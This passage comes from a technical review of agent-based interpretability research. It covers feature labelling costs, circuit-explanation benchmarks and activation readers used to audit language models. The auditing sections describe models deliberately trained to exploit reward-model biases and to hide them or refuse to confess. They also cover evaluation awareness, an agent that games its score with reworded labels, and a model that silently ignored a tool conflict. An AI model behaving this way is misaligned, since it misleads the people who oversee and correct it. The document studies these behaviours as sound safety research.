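The evidence on harder features conflicts. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* reports 7.7% greater prediction accuracy than existing methods on features chosen because they were difficult to interpret. It also describes a feature that had seemed opaque to the researchers until the agent found that it responds to conceptual parallelism. On this view, many features that look uninterpretable can be explained with more than one attempt.

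Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect instead that many features have no accurate one-sentence explanation. They sorted features by the share of total activation that falls on the most common token. When that share was at least half, their agent scored 91.6% and Delphi 89.5%. On the more diffuse features, the agent scored slightly below Delphi, and the best score by any method was also lower. Each group had only 5 to 12 features, so small differences between the methods mean little. Haklay and colleagues' circuit agent also did only about as well as a one-shot system.

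### Fitting the score instead of the feature

An agent that can see its score may improve the score without learning more about the feature. On one feature, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent tested four theories in five rounds of experiments. It then stopped investigating and tried 45 different wordings, which raised the score by 2%. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result did better than both the agent and Delphi.

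The score also affected which experiments the agent ran. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave it a tool for amplifying features, because they estimated that about 15% of features are better explained by their effect on the output. The agent rarely used the tool, since detection and fuzzing don't reward labels that describe a feature's effect on the output.

Parkhamchuk and Payne also asked interpretability researchers to label the same 27 features and told them to cover edge cases and effects on output. These labels averaged only 67.6%. For one feature, Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection, while the human label, which added "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. They think the human labels were more accurate but harder for the scorer to apply. This is a reason to doubt that a higher score always means a better label, though the finding isn't independent because they wrote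 the quality criteria themselves.

NeuronScope has a related problem. The simulator that chooses among the rewritten labels also provides the score that Liu and colleagues report. With eight versions in each of five rounds, it can choose from 40. Suppose all 40 were equally good descriptions of the neuron, and their scores on the chosen passages varied only by chance, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best would be expected to reach

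$$\mathbb{E}[\max(S_1,\dots,S_{40})] \approx \mu + 2.16\,\sigma$$

With σ = 0.04, that is a gain of about 0.09, as large as most of the gains in the table. Rewritten versions of one label are not independent, so the real effect is probably smaller. Scoring the winning label on passages that were not used to choose it would remove the effect.

Testing on new passages doesn't help if the measure is flawed, so the final test should also use a measure that the agent hasn't optimised. For example, SAGE's loop looks for labels whose test sentences activate the feature, and the share of sentences that did so nearly doubled. But the correlation with activations on existing passages, which the loop doesn't target, rose by only 0.07.

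### What the extra calls cost

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured the cost of both methods on 26 features, using GPT-4o mini.

| | One-shot label | Agent with four refinements |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the language model | 1 | 13 |
| Tokens | 727 | 16,867 |
| Time | 7 seconds | 176 seconds |
| Cost per feature | $0.0002 | $0.0061 |

At that price, labeling the roughly 12 million live features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary would cost about $73,000, compared with $2,400 for one-shot labels. Stronger models cost much more. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando estimate $0.12 per feature for the most expensive one they consider. That may be too low, because the same calculation gives $0.002 for GPT-4o mini, a third of what they measured. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent used 60,000 to 350,000 tokens in its longer runs and cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. For 12 million features, that would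 be roughly $5 million to $20 million.

Most of that money would go on features nobody ever looks at. It is cheaper to give every feature a one-shot label and run an agent only on those that someone plans to use, or whose labels fail when tested on a few counterexamples. Extra rounds also bring diminishing returns. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama neurons, scores rose mostly in the early rounds and had largely levelled off by the fifth.

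## Letting an agent explain a circuit

Once researchers know which components take part in a task, they still have to explain how the model performs it. Haklay and colleagues tested whether an agent could do this. They gave it the lists of components for six published circuits, and for each circuit it had to work out what every component does and group those with the same role.

### The task and the tools

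One of the six is the GPT-2 Small circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to detect that John appears twice and output the other name. The table gives the published account of how the 18 attention heads do this. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

| Group | Heads | Role |
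|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", look back to the first and mark the name as repeated |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that record to give a second signal that "John" is repeated |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
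| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the probability of the name they attend to, perhaps to limit overconfidence |

The agent runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and has three main tools:

- Attention patterns show how strongly a head draws on each earlier token. For a name mover at the final "to", most of the weight falls on "Mary".
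- The logit lens converts a component's output directly into probabilities for the next token, much as VocabProj does with a feature's direction. If "Mary" comes out on top, the head is pushing the model towards that answer.
- Activation patching is a causal intervention. It replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another and measures how the model's probabilities change. If "Mary" becomes less likely, the original output was helping.

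The agent's run on head 9.9 shows how it combines these methods. It first saw that the head put 0.81 of its attention on Joseph when Gregory was the giver, and that the logit lens often gave the attended name a probability above 0.9. It then listed five hypotheses, including that the head finds the recipient of a gift and that it finds whoever isn't acting, whatever the verb. To tell these two apart, the agent wrote sentences with other verbs, such as "Sarah talked to". It also swapped the order of the names and added a third person. It concluded that, after "to", the head promotes the name of a person who hasn't acted, but doesn't do this for companies. Removing the head's contribution lowered the correct name's probability by 0.08 to 0.16.

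This is close to the published role of a name mover, but it attributes too much to the head. In the published account, the S-inhibition heads determine which name to avoid, and head 9.9 copies the other name. The agent studied each head separately, so it could easily attribute the whole calculation to the head that outputs the answer.

### Six published circuits

The table lists the six circuits. An MLP is a layer's block of neurons. The last column gives the share of components in the largest published group, which is the accuracy someone would get by assigning every component to that group.

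| Task | Model | Components | Groups | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 | 22% |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | 29% |
| Greater-Than: finish "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 | 67% |
| Acronyms: add the "O" to "CE" for "Chief Executive Officer" | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 | 50% |
| Coloured Objects: give the colour of one of several objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 | 41% |
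| Entity Tracking: say which object is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | 63% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the agent's explanations by picking the published role that best matched each one. Haklay and colleagues counted how often GPT-5 picked the right role, first for single components and then for the groups the agent had formed. For a third score, they compared the agent's groups directly with the published ones, without GPT-5.

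The researchers ran the analysis three times per circuit. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of about 14 per component. The one-shot system, built on the same Claude model, received results from all three tools on ten prompts, with randomly selected counterparts for the patching. Both systems came fairly close to the experts but didn't consistently match them. They did about equally well, so either the agent's extra experiments helped little or the scores didn't measure the benefit.

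### Mistakes in the published answers

The agent is scored against the published account, which is sometimes wrong. In the Pythia circuit, the published role of head 2.6 is to attend to the previous token, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42%. The label has some basis, since 42% is far above chance for all but very short passages. But an agent that reported the exceptions might be more accurate than the experts and still receive a lower score.

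Entity Tracking has a larger problem of this kind. Its biggest group consists of 40 "value fetcher" heads, which should attend to the object in the box being asked about and copy it to the output. On 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 attended most strongly to the right object more than half the time, and head 14.13 did so in 2%. For head 24.5, the logit lens ranked a wrong object from the prompt first in 66% of cases. The patching results gave less reason for doubt, because replacing a head raised the right object's probability by 1% or more in at most 18% of examples for any head. So none of these heads regularly made the right answer less likely.

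Comparing final answers also doesn't show how a system reached them. To test whether one IOI head responds to grammar or to people, the agent wrote the prompt "The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to". The one-shot system couldn't run such a test. If both systems write the same description, they get the same score, even though only the agent has checked it on prompts beyond those provided.

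### Remembering or guessing the answer

Claude could also have learned the answer during training. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the IOI circuit, without giving it experimental results or web access, it named five of the six groups in the answer they print. It placed all 16 heads in those five groups correctly but made two wrong additions. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, though less accurately.

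Claude could largely recite the circuit, but the agent's work gave little sign of this. Claude didn't mention recognising the task, and most explanations didn't use the published terms, although the one-shot system once described head 9.9 as a "name mover". Both systems also made mistakes on the circuit, so an imperfect score is no evidence that a model hasn't seen the answer.

A model can also guess how a circuit works without remembering it. Claude said it didn't recognise the Entity Tracking circuit, but from a single example it proposed that early heads link each object to its box, later heads find the relevant box, and the last heads copy the object to the output. This broadly agrees with the published account.

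An agent needs even less knowledge to achieve some of the scores. In Greater-Than, all the heads belong to one published group and all the MLPs to the other, so an agent can group the components correctly by type alone. An accuracy of 60% would be impressive on IOI, but on Entity Tracking an agent could beat it by calling every head a value fetcher.

### The noise experiment

To find out whether the two systems used their evidence on IOI, Haklay and colleagues corrupted it. They shuffled each tool's results at random and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

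$$\text{result shown} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{shuffled}$$

The evidence is intact at α = 0 and meaningless at α = 1. The accuracy of both systems changed little until α exceeded 0.7, then fell substantially, whereas a system that only recited from memory would have done equally well at every level.

The fall shows that the systems weren't only reciting from memory, but it doesn't show that they could have explained a circuit they had never seen. Claude may have used the results to choose among the roles it remembered, which is easier than discovering them. The agent was also instructed to rely only on experimental results, so it may have described the corrupted results faithfully and ignored what it knew.

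The stable accuracy at lower noise levels is also ambiguous. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on "Mary" and almost none on any other token. At α = 0.6, "Mary" keeps 0.32 and a random token gets 0.48, so a single result would suggest the wrong word. But if the shuffle differs from prompt to prompt, the recipient's name stands out every time, while the false peak moves. Over ten prompts, a careful reader could still find the pattern, but so could a reader who already knew what to look for.

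### Testing the groups by swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no expert answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. An attention head has two parts, one that determines which tokens it attends to (KQ) and one that determines what it passes on from them (OV). The researchers swapped each part separately and measured the distance between two heads as

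$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far the model's next-token probabilities moved after the swap, and is zero if they stayed the same. The researchers used 40 examples per task.

A standard measure called the silhouette score then rates a grouping. For each head, let *a* be the average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* the average distance to the heads in the nearest other group:

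$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

If *a* is 0.20 and *b* is 0.25, the head scores 0.2. A negative score means the head resembles another group more than its own. A grouping's score is the average over all its heads. The table gives the results, with averages over repeated runs for the two systems.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
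| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured Objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity Tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than random grouping on every circuit but fell well short of the experts on most. The agent did better than the one-shot system on the two IOI circuits and slightly worse on the other three. Its lead of 0.11 on GPT-2 Small is about the same as the typical variation between runs, so the swap test doesn't show a general advantage for the agent either.

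On four of the five circuits, groupings with higher swap scores tended to agree better with the published groups (rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.74). Researchers could therefore run a system several times on a new circuit and keep the grouping with the best score. On the Pythia circuit, however, the correlation was only 0.03, so the best-scoring run would have been no more likely than the others to match the published groups.

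The swap test's main limit is that it doesn't check the descriptions. If an agent mixed up its descriptions of the name movers and the induction heads, the score would stay the same. The test also covers only attention heads, which may be why Greater-Than is missing, since its heads form a single group. Heads with little influence will look interchangeable whatever they do, while heads with the same job may look different if they sit in different layers, because swapping them gives each one input that its weights don't fit. On Coloured Objects, even the published groups scored only 0.02, and the test can't show whether the groups or the distance measure is at fault. Haklay and colleagues call the test a proof of concept.

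*ADAG* (2026) grades descriptions without an expert answer. It adapts OpenAI's simulation method to groups of features in an attribution graph, which maps how features influence one another and the output on a given prompt. A language model reads a group's description and predicts how the group affects next-token probabilities.

Forming the groups may not require an agent. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a language model the descriptions of a graph's features and had it group the features directly. These groups scored as well as groups made by people on automated measures of interpretability. Answering each of 100 questions about capitals required an intermediate fact, and the model formed a group for that fact in 97 cases. But a language model can often guess the intermediate fact from the question, so informed guessing could explain some of this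 success as well.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs circuits that the agent can't have read about, with components whose roles someone built in, so that nobody has to infer the correct answer. It should score the agent's investigation as well as its conclusion. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this, with a benchmark of 84 small networks whose circuits contain 163 components with known roles.

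Each network starts as a short program, which a compiler turns into weights. Further training makes the weights look more natural while each component keeps its function. One network outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so the input "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP in the first layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks. Khan and colleagues left out two indirect object identification (IOI) networks because agents may have memorized that circuit.

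Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it and tests that hypothesis by causal intervention. In this example, HyVE replaced the MLP's output for an "x" with its output for another letter, and vice versa. The network's answer changed almost exactly as if the letter itself had changed.

The table shows how HyVE did with four language models. The first four measures run from 0 to 1. The last is a human rating, from 0 to 2, of whether the planned experiment would test the hypothesis, based on a sample of 17 components.

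| Model | Role category | Description of component | Description of task | Code that ran | Soundness of test plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The scores for role category are less impressive than they look. Of the five categories, the most common is "mapper" for MLPs and "aggregator" for attention heads, and always choosing the most common category for the component's type would be right 64% of the time, without any experiments. The agent can also partly guess the task description, because it sees five examples of the network's inputs and outputs. The component descriptions are a harder test, and the best model scored 0.59 on them, with half marks for partly correct answers.

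The process scores help explain the failures. The three stronger models nearly always proposed roles that fitted their observations, but their tests often went wrong. GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments, yet almost half of its code failed. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its experiments often tested only part of the hypothesis. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the description scores fell from 0.58 to 0.51 for Claude and from 0.59 to 0.53 for Gemini, and hardly changed for the other two.

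Scoring the process also revealed a difference that didn't show up in scores for the final answer. On 31 of the tasks, Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code, described the task correctly as often as HyVE did with the same Claude model (77%). But Claude Code performed a causal intervention in only 15 of them. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network.

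Rerunning the code is another way to score the process. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that does this and applied it to 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by AI agents and ten by people. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, by a strict standard that counted a failure in any of three checking runs. In one study of acronyms, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but the rerun gave 0.72 because the agent had used only some of the examples.

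Researchers can also use planted mechanisms to test whether interpretability tools help agents. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B to answer yes or no by a hidden rule that depended on one to four of ten input fields. Agents saw ten of a model's answers, with or without the output of an interpretability tool, and had to predict its other answers. When the model gave no explanation or a false one, tools that estimate each field's influence from gradients improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Recovering a rule is a different task from explaining components, but circuit benchmarks could also use an agent that sees only the model's answers as a control.

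The planted circuits in Khan and colleagues' benchmark average about two components, which makes them much simpler than IOI. The team therefore also tried HyVE on a ten-component circuit in Meta's Llama 3 8B that adds three numbers. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, including one of the benchmark's authors, had published that circuit in 2025, after the agents' reported training cutoffs. Claude explained eight components correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini had written the best descriptions of the planted circuits, but here it got one right, two partly right and seven wrong, often because it mistook signals that accompany the answer for causes of it.

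Ten components are too few to rank the models, but Gemini's reversal suggests that success on planted circuits may not carry over to natural ones. The Llama test also has the same problem of relying on expert answers, because Khan and colleagues had to work out the correct roles themselves. *AgenticInterpBench* is now a public dataset that includes the annotated Llama circuit, so future models may learn the answers in training, which would make the test unfair.

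## Using agents and activation readers to find hidden behaviour

Researchers can plant a flaw in a full-sized language model, much as Khan and colleagues planted mechanisms in small networks. They train the model to misbehave in one particular way and to hide it, then ask an agent to find out what is wrong. Because the researchers chose the flaw, they can check the agent's report against it. They can't check labels for a sparse autoencoder's features this way, because nobody knows the correct labels.

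### A flawed model and its root cause

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a flawed version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had trained in two stages. In the first stage, the training text included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training. The documents listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it puts chocolate in recipes and avoids telling users to see a doctor.

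To pass the test, an agent has to discover that the model has learned that its habits exploit errors in reward models, not just notice a habit such as the chocolate.

In 2025, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave this task to auditing agents with access to a sparse autoencoder. The agents could succeed only when the autoencoder's training text included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the autoencoder was essentially a complicated search engine for incriminating text. In a real audit, such an autoencoder could miss the cause of a flaw if that cause is rare in the training text or emerges only from many documents together.

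### Fifty-six models to audit

A tool that works on one flawed model may fail on others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They made four versions for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of teaching the model to hide it.

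Half the models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown the behaviour.

At this point many of the models confessed when asked, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers collected prompts that drew out confessions, had a language model remove the revealing parts of the answers, and trained the flawed models on the edited versions. A stricter variant also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and models trained this way confessed less often. The researchers then tested each of the 56 models in 50 scenarios, and all of them showed their flawed behaviour more strongly than unmodified Llama.

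The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, and in most configurations it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and a judge model counts the run as a success if any guess matches the planted behaviour. Each configuration gets 16 runs per model, for a total of 896.

Ten guesses is generous, because an agent that never spoke to the model could list ten common chatbot faults, probably including flattery. That agent's success rate would be a fairer baseline than zero.

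### Turning an activation into text and back

Tools that read activations could help an auditor when a model won't confess. A natural language autoencoder does this without anyone deciding in advance what to look for. It works in four steps:

1. Take the subject model's activations at one layer and one token, as a list of numbers **h**, and rescale the list to length 1.
2. Give **h** to the verbaliser, a copy of the subject model. Its prompt asks for a description of the vector and contains a slot where **h** replaces the numbers that would normally represent a word. The verbaliser writes four or five short passages of text, **z**.
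3. Give **z** to the reconstructor, another copy of the subject model that stops at the layer **h** came from. It sees only the text and produces an estimate **ĥ** of the original list.
4. Adjust both copies to reduce the average error:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2,\qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}=AR(\mathbf{z}),\quad \mathbf{z}\sim AV(\mathbf{h})$$

*AV* is the verbaliser and *AR* the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

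An unmodified copy of the subject model writes nonsense when used as the verbaliser, because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both the verbaliser and the reconstructor some initial training. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at each point. The verbaliser was trained to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor was trained to produce the activations from the summaries. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to the style of the summaries.

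The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}\|^2}$$

Here **h̄** is the average activation, so always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm-up typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and full training reached 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models. Full training also made the descriptions more informative on five tests with known answers, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6, it raised the score from 83% to 86%, so the warm-up had already supplied most of the useful information.

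### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

Suppose the verbaliser wrote "Paris" whenever the activation represented Berlin, and "Berlin" whenever it represented Paris. The reconstructor would learn the same swap, and the error would be as low as with true descriptions. The same holds for any one-to-one recoding π of the text:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi\circ AV,\; AR\circ\pi^{-1})=\mathcal{L}(AV,\,AR)$$

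Only the warm-up and the penalty encourage the verbaliser to use words in their ordinary sense. The warm-up trained it to imitate Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking, and nobody had checked those guesses against the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code by shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information doesn't depend on the exact wording. However, this test wouldn't detect a code that consistently swapped Paris and Berlin, because the swap would survive translation.

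Šekrst and Geld develop the objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026). In their view, a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining what that activation does, much as a fingerprint identifies a person without describing them.

Šekrst and Geld's example of a better standard is an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found a feature for Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A wrong explanation would probably have failed this test, because the model's answer didn't depend on how the researchers had described the feature. In a natural language autoencoder, the part that writes the description and the part that checks it are trained together, so they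 can share a mistake. Šekrst and Geld accept that the better standard is hard to meet, since tracing one prompt took a great deal of human work.

The developers warn readers not to trust their verbaliser's individual claims. It often makes false statements about the subject model's input, and more training doesn't make them less frequent. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that wasn't in the text. General themes were more often right than specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often right than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim also tended to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

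All of these checks concern the text the model had read, which anyone can consult. The same rules of thumb may not apply to claims about the model's reasoning, which are the claims an auditor needs most.

Causal intervention offers some evidence about whether a verbaliser's descriptions are accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and at the line break the verbaliser described a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model's activations in the direction of the difference between them. The model's rhyme changed about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". Replacing the original activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, so the result depended on exaggerating the difference.

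In another experiment, the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and used the difference in the same way. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and a random push of the same kind worked less well. The researchers take this as evidence that the description had captured the model's belief about what earned the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the difference carries the content of the edit, so the model might respond to it much as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers lose points. They think the experiment shows that the activation influences the choice, but not that it is a belief.

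### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers a researcher's questions about an activation instead of writing a free description. The oracle, named by Karvonen and colleagues, is a copy of the base model with a small amount of extra training that takes an activation as part of its input. It learns from examples where the researchers know the answer, for instance because an instruction in the original text reveals it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to test whether the subject model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The researchers ask the oracle about activations from three depths in the network, and they present the two options in both orders in case it favours whichever comes last.

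A direct question is convenient, but it gives the oracle a hint about what to invent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question changed scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, confidently gave an unrelated answer about making a brand name memorable. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes a control in which the oracle receives activations from the same words in different earlier contexts. If the answers stay the same, the oracle may be relying only on the words. Confidence scores can help an auditor set doubtful answers aside, but *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that some confident answers will still be wrong.

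### Whether the readers help an auditor

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders on the flawed Haiku 3.5 model. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditing agent because it had no knowledge of the published test. They trained both a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text that didn't include the invented documents. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted Claude Opus 4.6's instructions until its grades agreed with theirs. Opus then graded the agents' reports.

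Agents with only conversation and the natural language autoencoder could find the root cause. The researchers had not reliably seen agents do this with earlier tools and no training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions across the answer, and found one that described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The natural language autoencoder also raised success rates for agents that could search all the training data. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, and it didn't reliably help in any configuration.

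Search alone worked well when it was limited to the right data. Agents that could search only the first stage's text often typed "reward model" and found the fictional study almost at once, and the autoencoder didn't help them. Agents with all the data did worse because they expected the cause to be in the later training and mostly searched there.

The verbaliser might also have mentioned reward models whatever activation it received, because it began as a copy of the flawed model and its weights already carried knowledge of the fictional study. But at a later layer, its descriptions mentioned specific biases and not reward models, so the choice of activation made a difference. A more direct control would be to give the verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and count how often it mentions reward models.

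AuditBench's results are less favourable to tools that read or change activations. The table shows average success rates for several of its other tools. For the tool in the last column, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the answers to the agent.

| Extra tool | What it does | Agent alone | With helper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% | – |
| Text completion | The model continues raw text outside the chat format | about 35% | 58.0% |
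| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message | about 35% | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The agent supplies the first words of the answer | about 35% | 51.6% |
| Petri | Another auditing agent supplies 50 test conversations | 30.9% | – |
| Honesty steering | A program pushes the activations towards honesty | 22.3% | – |

Activation oracles and a steering method based on confessions were the strongest of the five tools that use activations. Each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. This is only weak evidence that they help, because a tool with no effect would win on about seven by chance. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

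The tools' effect depended on how the models had been trained. The five tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, but success stayed at about 34% for models that had learned from conversations. Tools that had helped on easier models often made the agent do worse on models with the stricter training against confession.

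Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can uncover good evidence without helping the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and say it can arise because the agent underuses the tool, fails to separate signal from noise, or fails to turn evidence into a hypothesis. Noise could be a particular problem with their activation oracle, which describes every token of 50 prompts five times. If the prompts averaged only 20 tokens, it would produce 5,000 descriptions.

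Oracles can do well when tested without an agent that uses their answers. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.849 for one oracle across five tests, including tests for flattery and for cheating to earn rewards. Changing the oracle's training data raised its score for cheating from 0.808 to 0.950 but lowered the other four scores, so a good result for one kind of misbehaviour may not carry over to others.

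### Tools, tasks or baselines

The two audits differ in too many ways to show that natural language autoencoders are better than activation oracles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' agent could provoke a suspicious answer and then read the activations behind it, whereas AuditBench's oracle read activations from a fixed set of general prompts. The audits also used different agents, and Sonnet 4.6 may make better use of noisy evidence than Haiku 4.5.

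The task probably matters at least as much. The flawed Haiku had learned about its biases from documents, and AuditBench's activation tools also did best on models that had learned from documents. Success in AuditBench means identifying the hidden behaviour, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mainly asked for the root cause. Their autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. On that measure, the closest to AuditBench's, the two studies agree more than their headline results suggest.

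Different baselines explain some of the remaining difference. AuditBench's best tools were large numbers of conventional prompts, which are much harder to beat than ordinary chat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared their method with sparse autoencoders and data search. The most informative next experiment would be to add natural language autoencoders to AuditBench and compare them with the helper model's prompts, using the same agent.

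Other studies also suggest that the usefulness of these tools depends on the task. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent audited clinical models with planted biases. All three activation-based tools helped it find racial bias, but on models with an age bias, steering lowered its recovery score by 0.21. Using conversation alone, the agent did much better on models that stated their bias more often (a correlation of 0.79). A planted flaw that a model readily mentions is therefore a poor test of whether reading activations helps.

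*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested the effect of giving background information to Petri, the auditing agent in the table. Access to an outside codebase sometimes reduced how much of the target behaviour Petri drew out of the model. Transcripts of the model's earlier behaviour gave no convincing benefit.

### Audits of real models

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Nobody had deliberately planted a behaviour in the model for the audit to find, so the researchers had no known answer to compare with the autoencoders' descriptions and needed other evidence to check them.

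In one case, early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions kept referring to the user as a Russian speaker long before the model switched languages. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. Anyone with access to the data can confirm the finding by reading these examples, without relying on the descriptions.

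In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had relied on an answer it had already worked out, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

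The audit also looked for evaluation awareness, which is when a model recognises that it is being tested. This awareness could make test results a poor guide to ordinary use, and a model may not mention it. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response, had the verbaliser describe them, and marked the response as aware if a grader found a clear reference to testing in any description. The method marked more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in writing. It also marked two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

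These percentages depend heavily on the rule. If a share *q* of the descriptions would set off the grader, the chance of marking a response is

$$P=1-(1-q)^{50}$$

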